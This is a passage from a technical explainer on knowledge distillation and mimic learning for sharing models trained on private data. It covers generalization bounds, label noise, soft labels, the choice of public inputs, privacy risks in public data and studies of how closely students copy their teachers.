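Suppose first that some student on the list can copy the teacher exactly, and that training finds one that agrees with the teacher on all m inputs. The danger is that this student is a bad copy that got lucky. A student whose true disagreement exceeds ε agrees with the teacher on one random input with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such students, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting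 this equal to a small δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

dis(S, T) ≤ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / m.

If no student on the list can copy the teacher exactly, some disagreement remains even on the training inputs, and the true figure may be higher than the measured one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent draws strays from its expected value. It puts the chance that a given student's measured disagreement is more than t too low at no more than e^(−2mt²). The same reasoning then gives

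dis(S, T) ≤ measured disagreement + √([ln N + ln(1/δ)] / 2m).

With 57,900 public inputs, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 2^100 possible students (every student that 100 bits can describe), the first formula limits disagreement to about 0.125%. The second allows up to 2.5 percentage points more than the owner measured, a margin twenty times as large. Halving the first figure takes twice as many public inputs, and halving the second takes four times as many.

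Most models have continuous weights, so the set of possible students is infinite. The theory then replaces ln N with the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the students can label in every possible way. In the analysis by Bassily and colleagues, the number of public inputs needed for a target error α grows as d/α². Liu and colleagues reduce this to d/α, ignoring logarithmic factors, under a condition that limits how often the true answer is close to a coin flip. Under that condition, the labels mostly match those of the best possible student, so the student can nearly copy them and needs fewer inputs.

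These bounds are too loose to be useful for large neural networks. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 billion) possible settings. With the 217,642 imaging reports that Dana-Farber took from MIMIC, the first formula gives an upper bound on disagreement of about 5,100, although disagreement cannot exceed 1. The formula counts every setting of the weights as a separate student that might fit by luck. In practice, vast numbers of settings compute nearly the same function, and training that starts from a public language model reaches only a few of them. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) avoids counting students. It bounds the student's generalization error, the gap between its performance on training data and on new data, by the teacher's own gap plus a term for how much the two training processes differ. That difference is hard to measure for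 a real network.

A simpler option is for the owner to keep some public inputs out of training and compare the finished student with the teacher on those. This tests only one student, so N = 1. With 20,000 held-out inputs, the second formula adds just 0.87 points to the measured disagreement, however large the network is, and labelling the extra inputs only requires running the teacher.

### Checking the limit on network intrusion data

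*Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model* contains enough numbers to test the inequality. The researchers used about 136,000 records of network connections, each with 41 features such as the protocol and the number of bytes sent. Some connections were normal and others were attacks, such as attempts to overload a machine or gain control of it. The researchers pooled the records and split them randomly into three parts: 57,900 as private data, 57,900 as public inputs with the labels deleted, and 20,173 for the final test.

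The teacher, a random forest, was wrong on 0.34% of the test records. The student, also a random forest, disagreed with the teacher's labels on 0.17% of the public inputs in tenfold cross-validation. The inequality therefore predicts a student error of at most about 0.51%, and the actual figure was 0.41%. (The published false-positive and false-negative rates look as if someone swapped them, but that does not affect the accuracy.)

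If the student disagreed with the teacher at the same rate on the test records, they differed on about 34 of them. The student made about 14 more errors than the teacher, so it must have missed about 24 records that the teacher got right and corrected about 10 of the teacher's errors. The inequality was too pessimistic because it counts those ten corrections as mistakes. The ceiling is an estimate, since each cross-validated student trained on only nine tenths of the public inputs.

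In the same experiment, the researchers also tried students of the wrong kind. A support vector machine, which separates the classes with a single boundary, disagreed with the teacher's labels on 5.5% of the public inputs. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent, disagreed on 12%. Both had done about as badly on the true labels. More public inputs would probably have helped them little, because most of the disagreement came from what these models cannot represent.

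A decision tree, by contrast, made fewer errors when predicting the teacher's labels (0.37%) than the true ones (0.51%). The random forest's error rate was also lower on the teacher's labels, at 0.17% compared with 0.36%. The teacher's labels are easier to predict because a trained teacher applies a fixed rule, while real labels include cases that no rule based on the available features gets right. The student's 99.83% in cross-validation does not mean that it beat the teacher's 99.64%, because the first figure measures agreement with the teacher and the second measures accuracy on the true labels.

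The study tested mimic learning in the easiest possible setting. The private and public records came from the same pool, so the teacher was equally reliable on both, and the student was the same type of model as the teacher. The method worked in this setting, but that doesn't guarantee it will work for a hospital that uses another hospital's documents.

### Random mistakes average out, but systematic ones do not

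A student that copies flawed labels need not inherit the flaws. Suppose that a teacher has the right rule for a yes-or-no question, but that chance flips a share η of its labels, regardless of the input. Let D be the student's disagreement with the labels as they were before flipping. The student disagrees with a label it receives in two cases: it departs from the right answer and the label is intact, or it gives the right answer and the label is flipped. Its measured disagreement is therefore

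(1 − η)D + η(1 − D) = η + (1 − 2η)D.

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, η, is below one half, a student's disagreement with the labels rises with its true error rate, D, so the student that fits the flawed labels best is also the closest to the truth. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect student disagrees with 20% of them, while a student that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 23%. Choosing the better fit picks the perfect student, even though its teacher is right only 80% of the time.

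Learning from randomly flipped labels takes more public inputs. When chance flips 20% of the labels, a five-point difference between two students shrinks to three points. Finding the smaller difference reliably takes up to 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many inputs, where η is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The student must also be unable to memorise the individual flips, because a large network that reproduces every label it trained on also reproduces the noise.

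An ordinary teacher gives the same input the same label every time, so its errors look random to a student only to the extent that the student cannot predict them from the input. A teacher that overfitted its private records may make scattered, unrelated errors, and a student that learns smoother patterns will avoid many of them. In methods that add noise to teachers' votes, some of the errors really are random.

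Suppose instead that the teacher treats the word "new" in a scan report as a sign of progression, even when the report describes a new but harmless cyst. It may give the same wrong label to thousands of such reports in the public inputs. The student will learn this rule as readily as a correct one, and more public inputs will only make it copy the teacher more closely. High agreement between the two models won't reveal the error, because both make it.

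If the student could in principle learn the true rule, its error is at most twice the teacher's, plus sampling error. The true rule disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is wrong, so the student that fits the teacher best disagrees with it no more often than that, apart from sampling error. Bassily and colleagues use this reasoning to show that labels with an error of at most 7α lead to a disagreement of at most 8α, and so to a student error of at most 15α. A teacher that is wrong on 20% of inputs could therefore produce a student that is wrong on none of them or on about 40%, depending on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes.

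### Why soft labels carry more information

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) explain the value of soft labels in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. They start from the loss a classifier should ideally minimise, which is averaged over all inputs, with every possible answer weighted by its true probability. A human-labelled dataset contains only one answer per input, which they treat as a random draw from those probabilities.

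Suppose that 70% of reports worded in a certain way come from patients whose cancer has progressed. Estimating that figure from yes-or-no labels with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 such reports (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²). A perfect soft label would give the same figure from a single report.

The general argument splits the variance of the student's loss ℓ into two parts,

Var(ℓ) = Var(E[ℓ | x]) + E[Var(ℓ | x)].

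The first part comes from differences between inputs x, and the second from randomness in the label. A teacher that gives the true probabilities removes the second part, so the loss on a limited training set becomes a more reliable guide to the loss on new data. This makes no difference for inputs whose answer is certain. In a simulation with ten features and known probabilities, Menon and colleagues found that soft labels raised accuracy most when there were few training examples.

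This theory compares soft labels with human ones, but an owner who picks a label format is choosing between two outputs of the same teacher. The teacher's hard label is its probability rounded to 0 or 1, which adds no randomness but still discards a lot of information. If a teacher computes its log odds as a weighted sum of ten features plus a constant, the logits for eleven inputs are normally enough to solve for the ten weights and the constant, and so copy the teacher exactly. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, so even thousands of them leave some uncertainty about where the boundary is.

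Hinton and colleagues saw a large effect from soft labels in speech recognition. Trained on all the data with ordinary labels, their network classified 58.9% of short test frames of sound correctly. With only 3% of the data, it overfitted and reached 44.5% at best. With the same 3% and soft labels from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0% without early stopping. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label format from the effect of more data, because the soft labels also drew on the other 97%. This is useful for mimic learning, where the student has to learn from records it never sees. A third run with the teacher's hard labels would have shown how much the probabilities themselves contributed.

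### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the effect for a student whose training inputs are separate from the teacher's, as they are in mimic learning. Let R̃ be a student's loss on m teacher-labelled inputs and R its ideal loss. Let p_T(x) be the teacher's probabilities, p*(x) the true ones, and ℓ(x) the list of losses for each possible answer. Then, for some constant C,

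E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ (1/m) · Var[p_T(x) · ℓ(x)] + C · (E‖p_T(x) − p*(x)‖)².

Adding more public inputs shrinks the first term but not the second. This is the soft-label counterpart of copying a teacher's systematic errors. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) likewise bounds the student's performance using the squared error of the teacher's probabilities.

An accurate teacher can still have a large second term, because accuracy is not part of it. If a teacher gives the right class a probability of 99% when the true probability is 60%, it loses no accuracy, but its soft labels are misleading. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, and used each to teach the same shallow student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, and the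 14-layer teacher produced the best student. An owner who plans to use soft labels should therefore compare candidate teachers by their loss on held-out private records as well as their accuracy.

In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) found the same pattern with a different technique. They averaged each trained network's predictions over many plausible settings of its weights, which tends to give more realistic probabilities. All the teachers became slightly less accurate, but the students improved in 11 of 12 teacher-student pairings. In one pairing, the teacher's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.8%, while the student's rose from 69.4% to 72.5%.

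Their theory concerns stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. With single labels, the weights keep moving even around their best possible values, because a report with a 70% chance of progression raises the student's prediction when its label is yes and lowers it when the label is no. If the labels are exact probabilities and the student can match them, it can fit every example at once, and the adjustments fall to zero. Noisy soft labels bring back some of the movement, and they are better than single labels only while their noise is smaller than the randomness of the single labels. By Morad and colleagues' formula, noise of a given size does the most harm when the true probability of a class is small.

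### Better students or only faster training

Researchers dispute whether teacher labels lead to better models at all. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that the benefit is speed. They study generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a student that sees only some of the teacher's features. They prove that the student eventually reaches the same weights whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on the true labels. Before then, teacher labels produce less random error, and the reduction grows with the variance of the true labels.

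In linear regression, a student trained on the teacher's labels ends up with the same fit as one trained on the original labels. Fitting a model projects the labels onto the patterns its features can express, and projecting first onto all the teacher's features and then onto the student's subset of them gives the same result as projecting onto the subset directly. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on labels from GPT-2 medium. The student needed fewer steps than with the original text, and the reduction was largest on text whose next word was hardest to predict.

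This conflicts less with Menon and colleagues' account than it seems. When every training step uses a fresh input, training in fewer steps takes fewer inputs, which helps an owner who has few public inputs. When both methods cycle through one fixed dataset, Xie and colleagues assume that the teacher trained on that dataset too, so its predictions add no new information. In mimic learning, the teacher has learned from other records, and the true labels of the public inputs are usually unavailable. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that a simpler student does no worse in the long run when it learns from an ideal teacher's predictions instead of true labels.

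### Students that learn from an equal or weaker model

A student can also beat its teacher without random flips. In self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same design, the gain may come from a second round of regularisation, the pressure during training to keep a model simple. In regression, a penalty on large weights multiplies each pattern in the data by a factor between 0 and 1. A student trained under the same penalty on the teacher's predictions applies the factor again. This leaves a strong pattern with a factor of 0.95 at about 0.90 of its original size, and a weak one with a factor of 0.3 at 0.09. The student improves on its teacher if the weak patterns are mostly noise, but does worse if they are real.

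In experiments by Morad and colleagues, a student outperformed a teacher of the same design. A ResNet-18 image classifier scored 73.2%, and a second ResNet-18 that learned from it scored 75.9%. But both trained on the same pictures, and the student's training could also include the true labels. A student in mimic learning has neither the teacher's training data nor its labels, so this result is only weak evidence for mimic learning.

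Much of the recent theory concerns weak-to-strong generalization, the more surprising case in which a strong student learns from a weak teacher. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

One explanation treats the student's failure to copy as the source of the gain. Suppose that the average of any two possible students is also a possible student, and that the true rule is among them. The student that best fits the teacher in squared error is then the point in this set closest to the teacher. By the geometry of such sets,

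(student's error) ≤ (teacher's error) − (misfit),

where all three are mean squared differences and the misfit is the one between student and teacher. A teacher with an error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.03 gives a student with an error of at most 0.07. In the opening inequality disagreement was a cost, but here it is an improvement, because the student is departing from the teacher in the direction of the truth.

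Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that the expected gap depends on the misfit even when averages of possible students are not themselves possible students. They find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, roughly an average over plausible teachers. This average cancels errors peculiar to one teacher's training data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that, with abundant data, a nonlinear network can correct a linear teacher's labels early in training. They also observe that training for too long can then make the network worse.

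All these explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as more capacity or stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student without one in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a simple form of mimic learning. A teacher learns a linear regression from noisy labelled records, and a student of the same kind learns only from the teacher's predictions on m fresh inputs. Both train until they fit their labels exactly. If several sets of weights fit equally well, each model uses the smallest weights.

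The student copies the teacher perfectly, and so cannot beat it, when there are at least as many public inputs as features. With fewer inputs, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions those inputs cover, and it keeps more of that part in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If the teacher's errors lie mostly in directions where the inputs vary little, the student loses more error than useful signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses the same proportion of both and never beats the teacher.

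The useful range of m depends on how quickly the variation falls off. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance in direction i be i^(−α) and consider very large numbers of features. With α between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher when m is any fixed fraction of the number of features. With α between 2 and about 2.4, it does so only if that fraction is above a threshold. In a second model, where the student has more capacity than the teacher, the filtering comes from the number of public inputs or the student's size, whichever is more limited. When the student's size is the limit, extra public inputs only help.

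These results are for linear models, so their thresholds are not a sound basis for planning the training of a language model, but the general pattern may carry over. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's lead over a weaker teacher.

An owner who hopes the student will beat the teacher needs records with true labels to choose the right number of public inputs. Those labels show whether the student is correcting the teacher's mistakes or making new ones where the two disagree. Agreement with the teacher can't guide the choice, because it keeps rising as the student becomes a better copy.

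## Choosing the public inputs

A student learns the teacher's answers only for the public inputs it trains on. On other inputs it has to extrapolate, and its answers may differ from the teacher's.

### How far agreement carries over

Suppose an owner could sort all inputs into narrow kinds, such as follow-up chest scans of patients with lung cancer. Let p(x) be the share of public inputs that are of kind x, u(x) the share of that kind in use, and d(x) the rate at which student and teacher disagree on it. If no kind is more than B times as common in use as in the public set, then u(x) ≤ B · p(x) for every x, and

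disagreement in use = Σ u(x) d(x) ≤ B · Σ p(x) d(x) = B · (disagreement on the public set).

If the student and teacher disagree on 1% of public inputs and B = 5, they disagree on at most 5% of inputs in use. If the teacher misreads 5% of the inputs in use, the student therefore misreads at most 10%. The actual disagreement is usually lower than 5%, because it reaches that limit only if all of it falls on kinds of input that are exactly five times as common in use as among the public inputs.

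If a kind of input is missing from the public set, p(x) is zero and no value of B is large enough. The student may disagree with the teacher on every input of that kind, and no test on public inputs will reveal it. The owner can still apply the bound to the other kinds and add the missing kinds' share of use. If that share is 2%, the limit in the example rises from 5% to 7%.

A poor match also means that the student needs more public inputs. To offset a factor of B, the student needs B times as many if it can copy the teacher perfectly, and B² times as many if it can't. For B = 5, that is five times as many in the first case and 25 times as many in the second.

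B is hard to measure for free text, where almost no document occurs twice. One rough method is to train a classifier to tell private documents from public ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives odds of 5 to 1 that a document is private, documents like it are about five times as common among the private records as among the public ones. The method assumes that users' documents will resemble the private ones, and it uses the private records again.

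### A digit the student never saw

The bound does not cover missing inputs, but the student may still do well on them. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then trained a student on the same images without the 3s, using the teacher's soft labels. The student made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised 87% of the 3s without having seen one in training.

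The student could do this because the soft labels showed which of the other digits looked most like a 3. Most of its errors on 3s came from the bias, a constant that a network adds to its score for each class. The student had learned too low a bias for a class that was never the likely answer. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, compared with the teacher's 67. Only 14 of the student's errors were on 3s, though its errors on the other digits rose by 22.

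A student trained only on images of 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test images. Lowering its biases for those two digits reduced the error to 13.2%.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The student's images came from the teacher's own training set, and all digits consist of a few similar strokes. Hinton and colleagues also chose the new biases that scored best on the test images. An owner could choose them using private validation records, but this would reduce privacy to some extent. The student would have received almost no information about 3s from hard labels.

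### Unrelated images and mixtures of images

*Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images* (2017) was an early attempt to distil image classifiers with pictures from outside their training data, and it reported surprisingly good results. Later experiments show that the results depend heavily on how mismatched the pictures are. In *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021), Fang, Bao and colleagues trained teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and distilled them with pictures increasingly different from those photos. They also tried a method called MosaicKD, which generates more suitable pictures from the mismatched ones. The table gives the students' average accuracy over five teacher-student pairs. The teachers averaged 75.4%.

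| Images available for the student | Ordinary distillation | MosaicKD |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training images | 71.3% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10: similar photos in ten other classes | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet: varied photos of objects | 43.3% | 67.6% |
| Places365: photos of scenes | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| SVHN: photos of house numbers | 26.6% | 41.4% |

An owner should expect better results from ordinary web photos than those in the ImageNet and Places365 rows, because Fang and colleagues kept only the images on which the teacher was unsure. They did this to exclude any images that belonged to the teacher's classes.

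MosaicKD trains a generator to make images that meet three conditions. Small patches must look like patches of the available photos, the teacher must confidently assign the whole image to a class, and the student must still disagree with the teacher about it. Fur from one animal can then help form an image of another. The method recovers much of the lost accuracy, but less when the classes are very similar. When the teacher identified 200 bird species with 49.4% accuracy and the public images were scenes, the student reached 11.1% accuracy with ordinary distillation and 26.1% with MosaicKD.

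A student can learn something from its teacher even through unrelated images. In *Knowledge distillation* (2021), a student trained only on pictures of food, which the teacher had labelled as breeds of pet, recognised about 30% of real pets, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 37 breeds. Related images worked almost as well as pictures of pets, though sometimes only after much longer training. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) measured how often student and teacher agreed on a kind of image missing from training. In one pairing, agreement on edge drawings was 12% for an independently trained student and at least 30% with some distillation methods. Distillation had a real effect, but a student that disagrees with its teacher on most inputs is not useful to a hospital.

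An owner can also make a public set more varied by mixing its images. Mosafi, David and colleagues (2022) did this in *DNN Intellectual Property Extraction Using Composite Data* to show how an attacker could copy a commercial model. Their teacher classified CIFAR-10 photos with 90.48% accuracy. Students trained on its labels for 1.2 million shrunken ImageNet photos reached 87.46% with hard labels and 89.10% with soft ones. They then trained a student on composites, each a weighted average of two randomly chosen photos, and generated a million new ones for every pass through training. This student reached 89.59% with hard labels alone.

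Fresh inputs in every pass may explain part of that gain, since the other students were trained on the same photos repeatedly. The photos were also closer to the teacher's task than they seem. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) point out in *Position* that every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. Mosafi and colleagues' composites therefore show that mixing can help when the public set already covers the task.

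*The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) trains students using only crops and distortions of a single picture. These students scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% for students trained on the original data. For the CIFAR-100 teacher, the single picture worked better than 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos. The variety of small patterns seems to matter more than the number of source images.

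These tricks probably don't carry over to medical text. Photos of different things share edges and textures, but averaging two scan reports does not produce a report. Splicing their sentences together could produce a report in which the same tumour both grows and shrinks, and the teacher's label for it would mean little.

### A test on small health datasets

Baza and colleagues tested mimic learning on three collections of patient records. A random forest was the best teacher on all three, and they also chose one as the student.

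| Condition | Records | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 89.2% | 83.9% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 70,000 | 72.6% | 68.0% |

They conclude that teachers and students performed identically, but only the breast cancer result supports this. The heart disease scores are consistent with a test set of 93 patients, of whom the teacher classified 83 correctly and the student 78. A 95% confidence interval for the student's accuracy runs from about 76% to 91%, so a test this small can neither establish a gap nor rule out a large one. Even if the teacher and student had agreed on all 93 patients, their true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%.

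The cardiovascular gap of 4.7 points is less likely to be due to chance because the dataset is much larger. The teacher's low accuracy, which Baza and colleagues give as the cause, cannot fully explain the gap, because a student that copied the teacher exactly would have scored the same. The two models must have disagreed on at least 4.7% of the test records.

Baza and colleagues do not say where their unlabelled inputs came from. If they set aside part of each collection, the public inputs matched the private records as closely as possible, and the study does not show what happens when the match is poor. Dividing the heart data this way would also have left very few patients for each purpose.

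### Filtering, weighting and rare groups

A topic filter should keep negative examples as well as positive ones. Kehl and colleagues designed their keyword filter to keep documents about cancer or its absence, so it accepts a report containing "no evidence of malignancy". However, it misses reports that mention only "metastatic melanoma", because they contain none of its keywords. Reading a sample of the rejected documents would reveal such gaps.

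The filter can also let in inputs that the teacher labels badly. Dana-Farber's records came from patients with seven types of cancer, but the MIMIC documents could concern any type. A teacher trained without leukaemia reports will still label one, and the student will learn that label like any other. Memorial Sloan Kettering's test could not reveal this problem, because its patients all had cancers from five of the same seven types.

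If a useful kind of input is scarce in the public data, the owner can give it more weight. Suppose brain scan reports make up 2% of the public reports but 10% of the reports the student will handle in use. Multiplying the loss on each brain scan report by 5, and on every other report by 0.92, makes the training mix match the mix in use. This keeps all the data, but 20 reports with extra weight are still less varied than 100 different reports would be. If the owner counts private records to find the right mix, a formal privacy guarantee also requires adding noise to the counts.

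Rare groups need separate checks because high overall agreement can hide disagreement on them. If a group makes up 1% of the public inputs, a student can disagree with the teacher on every one of them and still show 99% agreement. The private test set may contain too few members of a rare group to check this. Of Dana-Farber's 3,213 patients with imaging reports, 119 were Black and 24 were under 30 when their tumours were sequenced. A random tenth of the patients would include about twelve Black patients and two or three patients under 30.

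Relying on the teacher to find more examples of a rare class can reduce accuracy. Fang and colleagues tried to balance their public images by resampling those that the teacher assigned to rare classes. Average accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.4% with CIFAR-10 and from 38.2% to 28.1% with Places365, because most of those images were misclassified outliers. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* recommends generating extra text about rare conditions instead. The private teacher still has to recognize those conditions well enough to label the text.

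### Near-duplicates of private records

Some public inputs may be close copies of private records, for example because both hospitals treated the same patient. The teacher may have memorised the answer for such a record, and duplicates tend to increase leakage. Researchers sometimes remove duplicates to keep a benchmark fair rather than to protect privacy. Tramèr and colleagues describe two projects that used ImageNet as private data and a Google collection of 4 billion web images as public data, after deleting near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures from the Google collection. To find copies in text, an owner can search for long runs of words that occur in both sets.

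Deleting public documents that match private records can reveal what is in those records. If the owner takes a well-known collection and publishes the list of documents it used, a missing document suggests that a matching document is among the private records. An owner who wants a formal guarantee can avoid this by choosing what to exclude with a rule that does not depend on the private records, such as excluding every hospital in the same city.

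### Generated inputs

Sometimes no suitable public inputs exist. This is common with tables, whose columns differ from one organisation to the next. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich, 2025) mentions a privacy project on Israel's birth registry that found only one open dataset of births in the world.

One proposal is to have a language model write stand-in records from the table's schema, which gives column names, short descriptions and permitted values. In the simpler version, the model writes the rows directly. In the other, it lists constraints, such as that a ten-year-old cannot have twelve years of schooling, then specifies which variables influence which and assigns probabilities to each relationship. A program then draws records from this specification. Neither version uses the private records, so neither weakens a privacy guarantee.

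Hod and colleagues used the stand-in records to pretrain classifiers before private training, which is a different task from distillation. For datasets with fewer than about 10,000 records, the benefit was similar to that of real public data. One complication for mimic learning is that stand-in records from the same batch are not independent draws, so a thousand of them may provide less variety than a thousand real records.

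A language model may already have been trained on the supposedly private data. To reduce that risk, Hod and colleagues chose two surveys whose private portions were released in April 2024, after the training cutoffs of some of their models, and also tested for memorisation. A hospital's internal records are less likely to be in a general model's training data, but the owner should still ask whether anyone has trained the generator on them.

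Clinical researchers now use generated text in a similar way. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Llama3-70B wrote clinical sentences around short phrases from real Spanish-language records, so that the researchers could publish a model trained on those sentences. The phrases had already appeared in print, and people had checked them for identifying details. The researchers also generated sentences about laboratory tests and physical symptoms, because many real sentences contain nothing psychiatric. This improves coverage, but privacy still depends on the manual check. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, a general model wrote both the questions and the answers, so no private teacher was involved.

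Researchers disagree about how closely such text resembles real notes. According to *Measuring the gap*, some studies find the match close enough to be useful, while others find that generated notes lack the style and detail of a particular institution. Several report noticeable drops in performance. The usual test on private records would reveal such a drop.

A generator that learns from the private teacher, as MosaicKD's does, is riskier. The teacher's responses shape every image, so the images can carry information about the private records. Inspecting them cannot rule this out. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) examines methods that train a model on private images, then adjust synthetic images until training new models on them has the same effect. The synthetic images did not obviously resemble the private images that had determined their content.

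*Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) adds noise to the teacher's answers instead. In each round, a generator makes inputs, the teacher labels them, the student trains on the noisy labels, and the generator adjusts. One version returns the teacher's chosen class with probability e^ε / (e^ε + c − 1), where c is the number of classes, and otherwise picks another class at random. With ten classes, it returns the chosen class 23% of the time at ε = 1 and 69% at ε = 3. The method uses the student's predictions to make correct labels more likely.

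Another option is to train a language model on the private records with differential privacy and use it to generate the inputs. The post-processing rule then covers everything it generates. But the privacy losses add up if the teacher that labels those inputs was trained on the same records. A generator with ε = 1 and labels with ε = 1 give a student with ε = 2.

### Whether public data are really public

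All of this assumes that the public inputs are harmless. Tramèr and colleagues argue that publicly accessible web data can still be sensitive. They criticise the practice of training a model on web data, refining it on private data with differential privacy, and calling the result private. The guarantee does not protect people in the web data. In mimic learning, the student trains directly on the public inputs, so it can memorise them no matter how much noise the owner adds to the labels.

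Their main example is a man called Peter W., whose phone number, address and email GPT-2 could complete because they had appeared online alongside some technical documents. Other people never chose to publish the text that GPT-2 trained on, such as the transcript of a private group chat that somebody had posted. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) raises the same concern about material that people post illegally or for use in one context only.

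*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such cases are common. The researchers audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that the collection includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and that its automatic face blurring missed at least 100 million real faces. People can ask for their data to be removed, but they have to know it is there.

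Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on information somebody has already published can add to the harm, because a model can spread scattered details to people who would never have found them. They compare this to doxxing, which harms someone even when each fact was already online. They acknowledge that this is a moral argument and that legal liability may differ. They also think it is unrealistic to rely only on developers explaining what the guarantee covers, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to work out which of their data it protects.

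The objection is strongest for students that generate text, although an attacker might still infer that a document was in a classifier's public set. De-identified hospital notes are themselves sensitive, because the patients never posted them. Kehl and colleagues gave those patients some protection too by releasing the Dana-Farber students through the archive that controls access to MIMIC.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest using curated sources or data whose owners have consented, but they leave open whether models trained only on such data would be as good. This is less of an obstacle when choosing public inputs than when pretraining a large model. Dana-Farber's imaging student needed 217,642 reports, few enough to search for identifiers and spot-check, whereas a pretraining set of 12.8 billion images is too large to review.

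## Student size, starting weights and length of training

A student may not copy its teacher closely even when the public inputs are well matched, because the result also depends on the student's size, its starting weights and how long it trains.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

In this made-up example, a teacher and a student each decide whether ten scan reports describe progression. Wrong answers are in bold.

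| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Teacher | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no | yes | no | no | **no** | no |
| Student | yes | **yes** | no | yes | no | **no** | no | no | yes | no |

Both models are right on eight reports, so they are equally accurate, but they agree on only six.

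High agreement can also mislead, because two accurate models agree often even if neither learned from the other. If one is 95% accurate and the other 75%, they agree on at least 70% of inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a control: a second student, trained in the same way from a different teacher, is tested for agreement with the first teacher. If the first student agrees with its teacher no more often than the second student does, it has learned the task but not its teacher's particular answers. In the paper's experiments, the second student's agreement with the first teacher was often nearly as high as the first student's.

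### Students that could match their teachers but do not

In many of their experiments, Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same design as its teacher, so the student could in principle end up with the same weights and copy the teacher perfectly.

On an easy task, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network that had learned from only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. It labelled up to about 750,000 images of handwritten characters to train the student, which was an identical network.

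On CIFAR-100, with a much larger network, ResNet-56, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80% even with 50,000 added synthetic images. As agreement rose, the student became less accurate, because it had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. With a group of five, the best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86% agreement.

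One of these experiments closely resembles mimic learning. Stanton and colleagues trained a teacher on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. A student that learned from the teacher's labels for the other half agreed with the teacher more often than a student that reused the teacher's images, but it was less accurate. The teacher had presumably fitted the true labels of its own images, so its labels for them contained few mistakes. Mimic learning lacks this advantage because the student learns from data the teacher wasn't trained on.

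The main obstacle was optimization, the search for weights that reduce the loss. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a weighted average of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still got stuck with 25% of the teacher's weights in the mix, but agreement rose to nearly 100% with 37.5%. The student could therefore represent the teacher's answers, but training that started too far from the teacher's weights did not find weights that reproduced them. An owner of private data cannot use this remedy, because it reuses the teacher's weights.

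### Very long training

*Knowledge distillation* reports that two changes brought students much closer to their teachers' accuracy. First, the teacher and student always saw the same version of each image. Researchers often save computation by having the teacher label each image once and then showing the student random crops, but the label may describe something the crop leaves out. Second, the students trained for far longer than usual. The most successful version also blended pairs of images.

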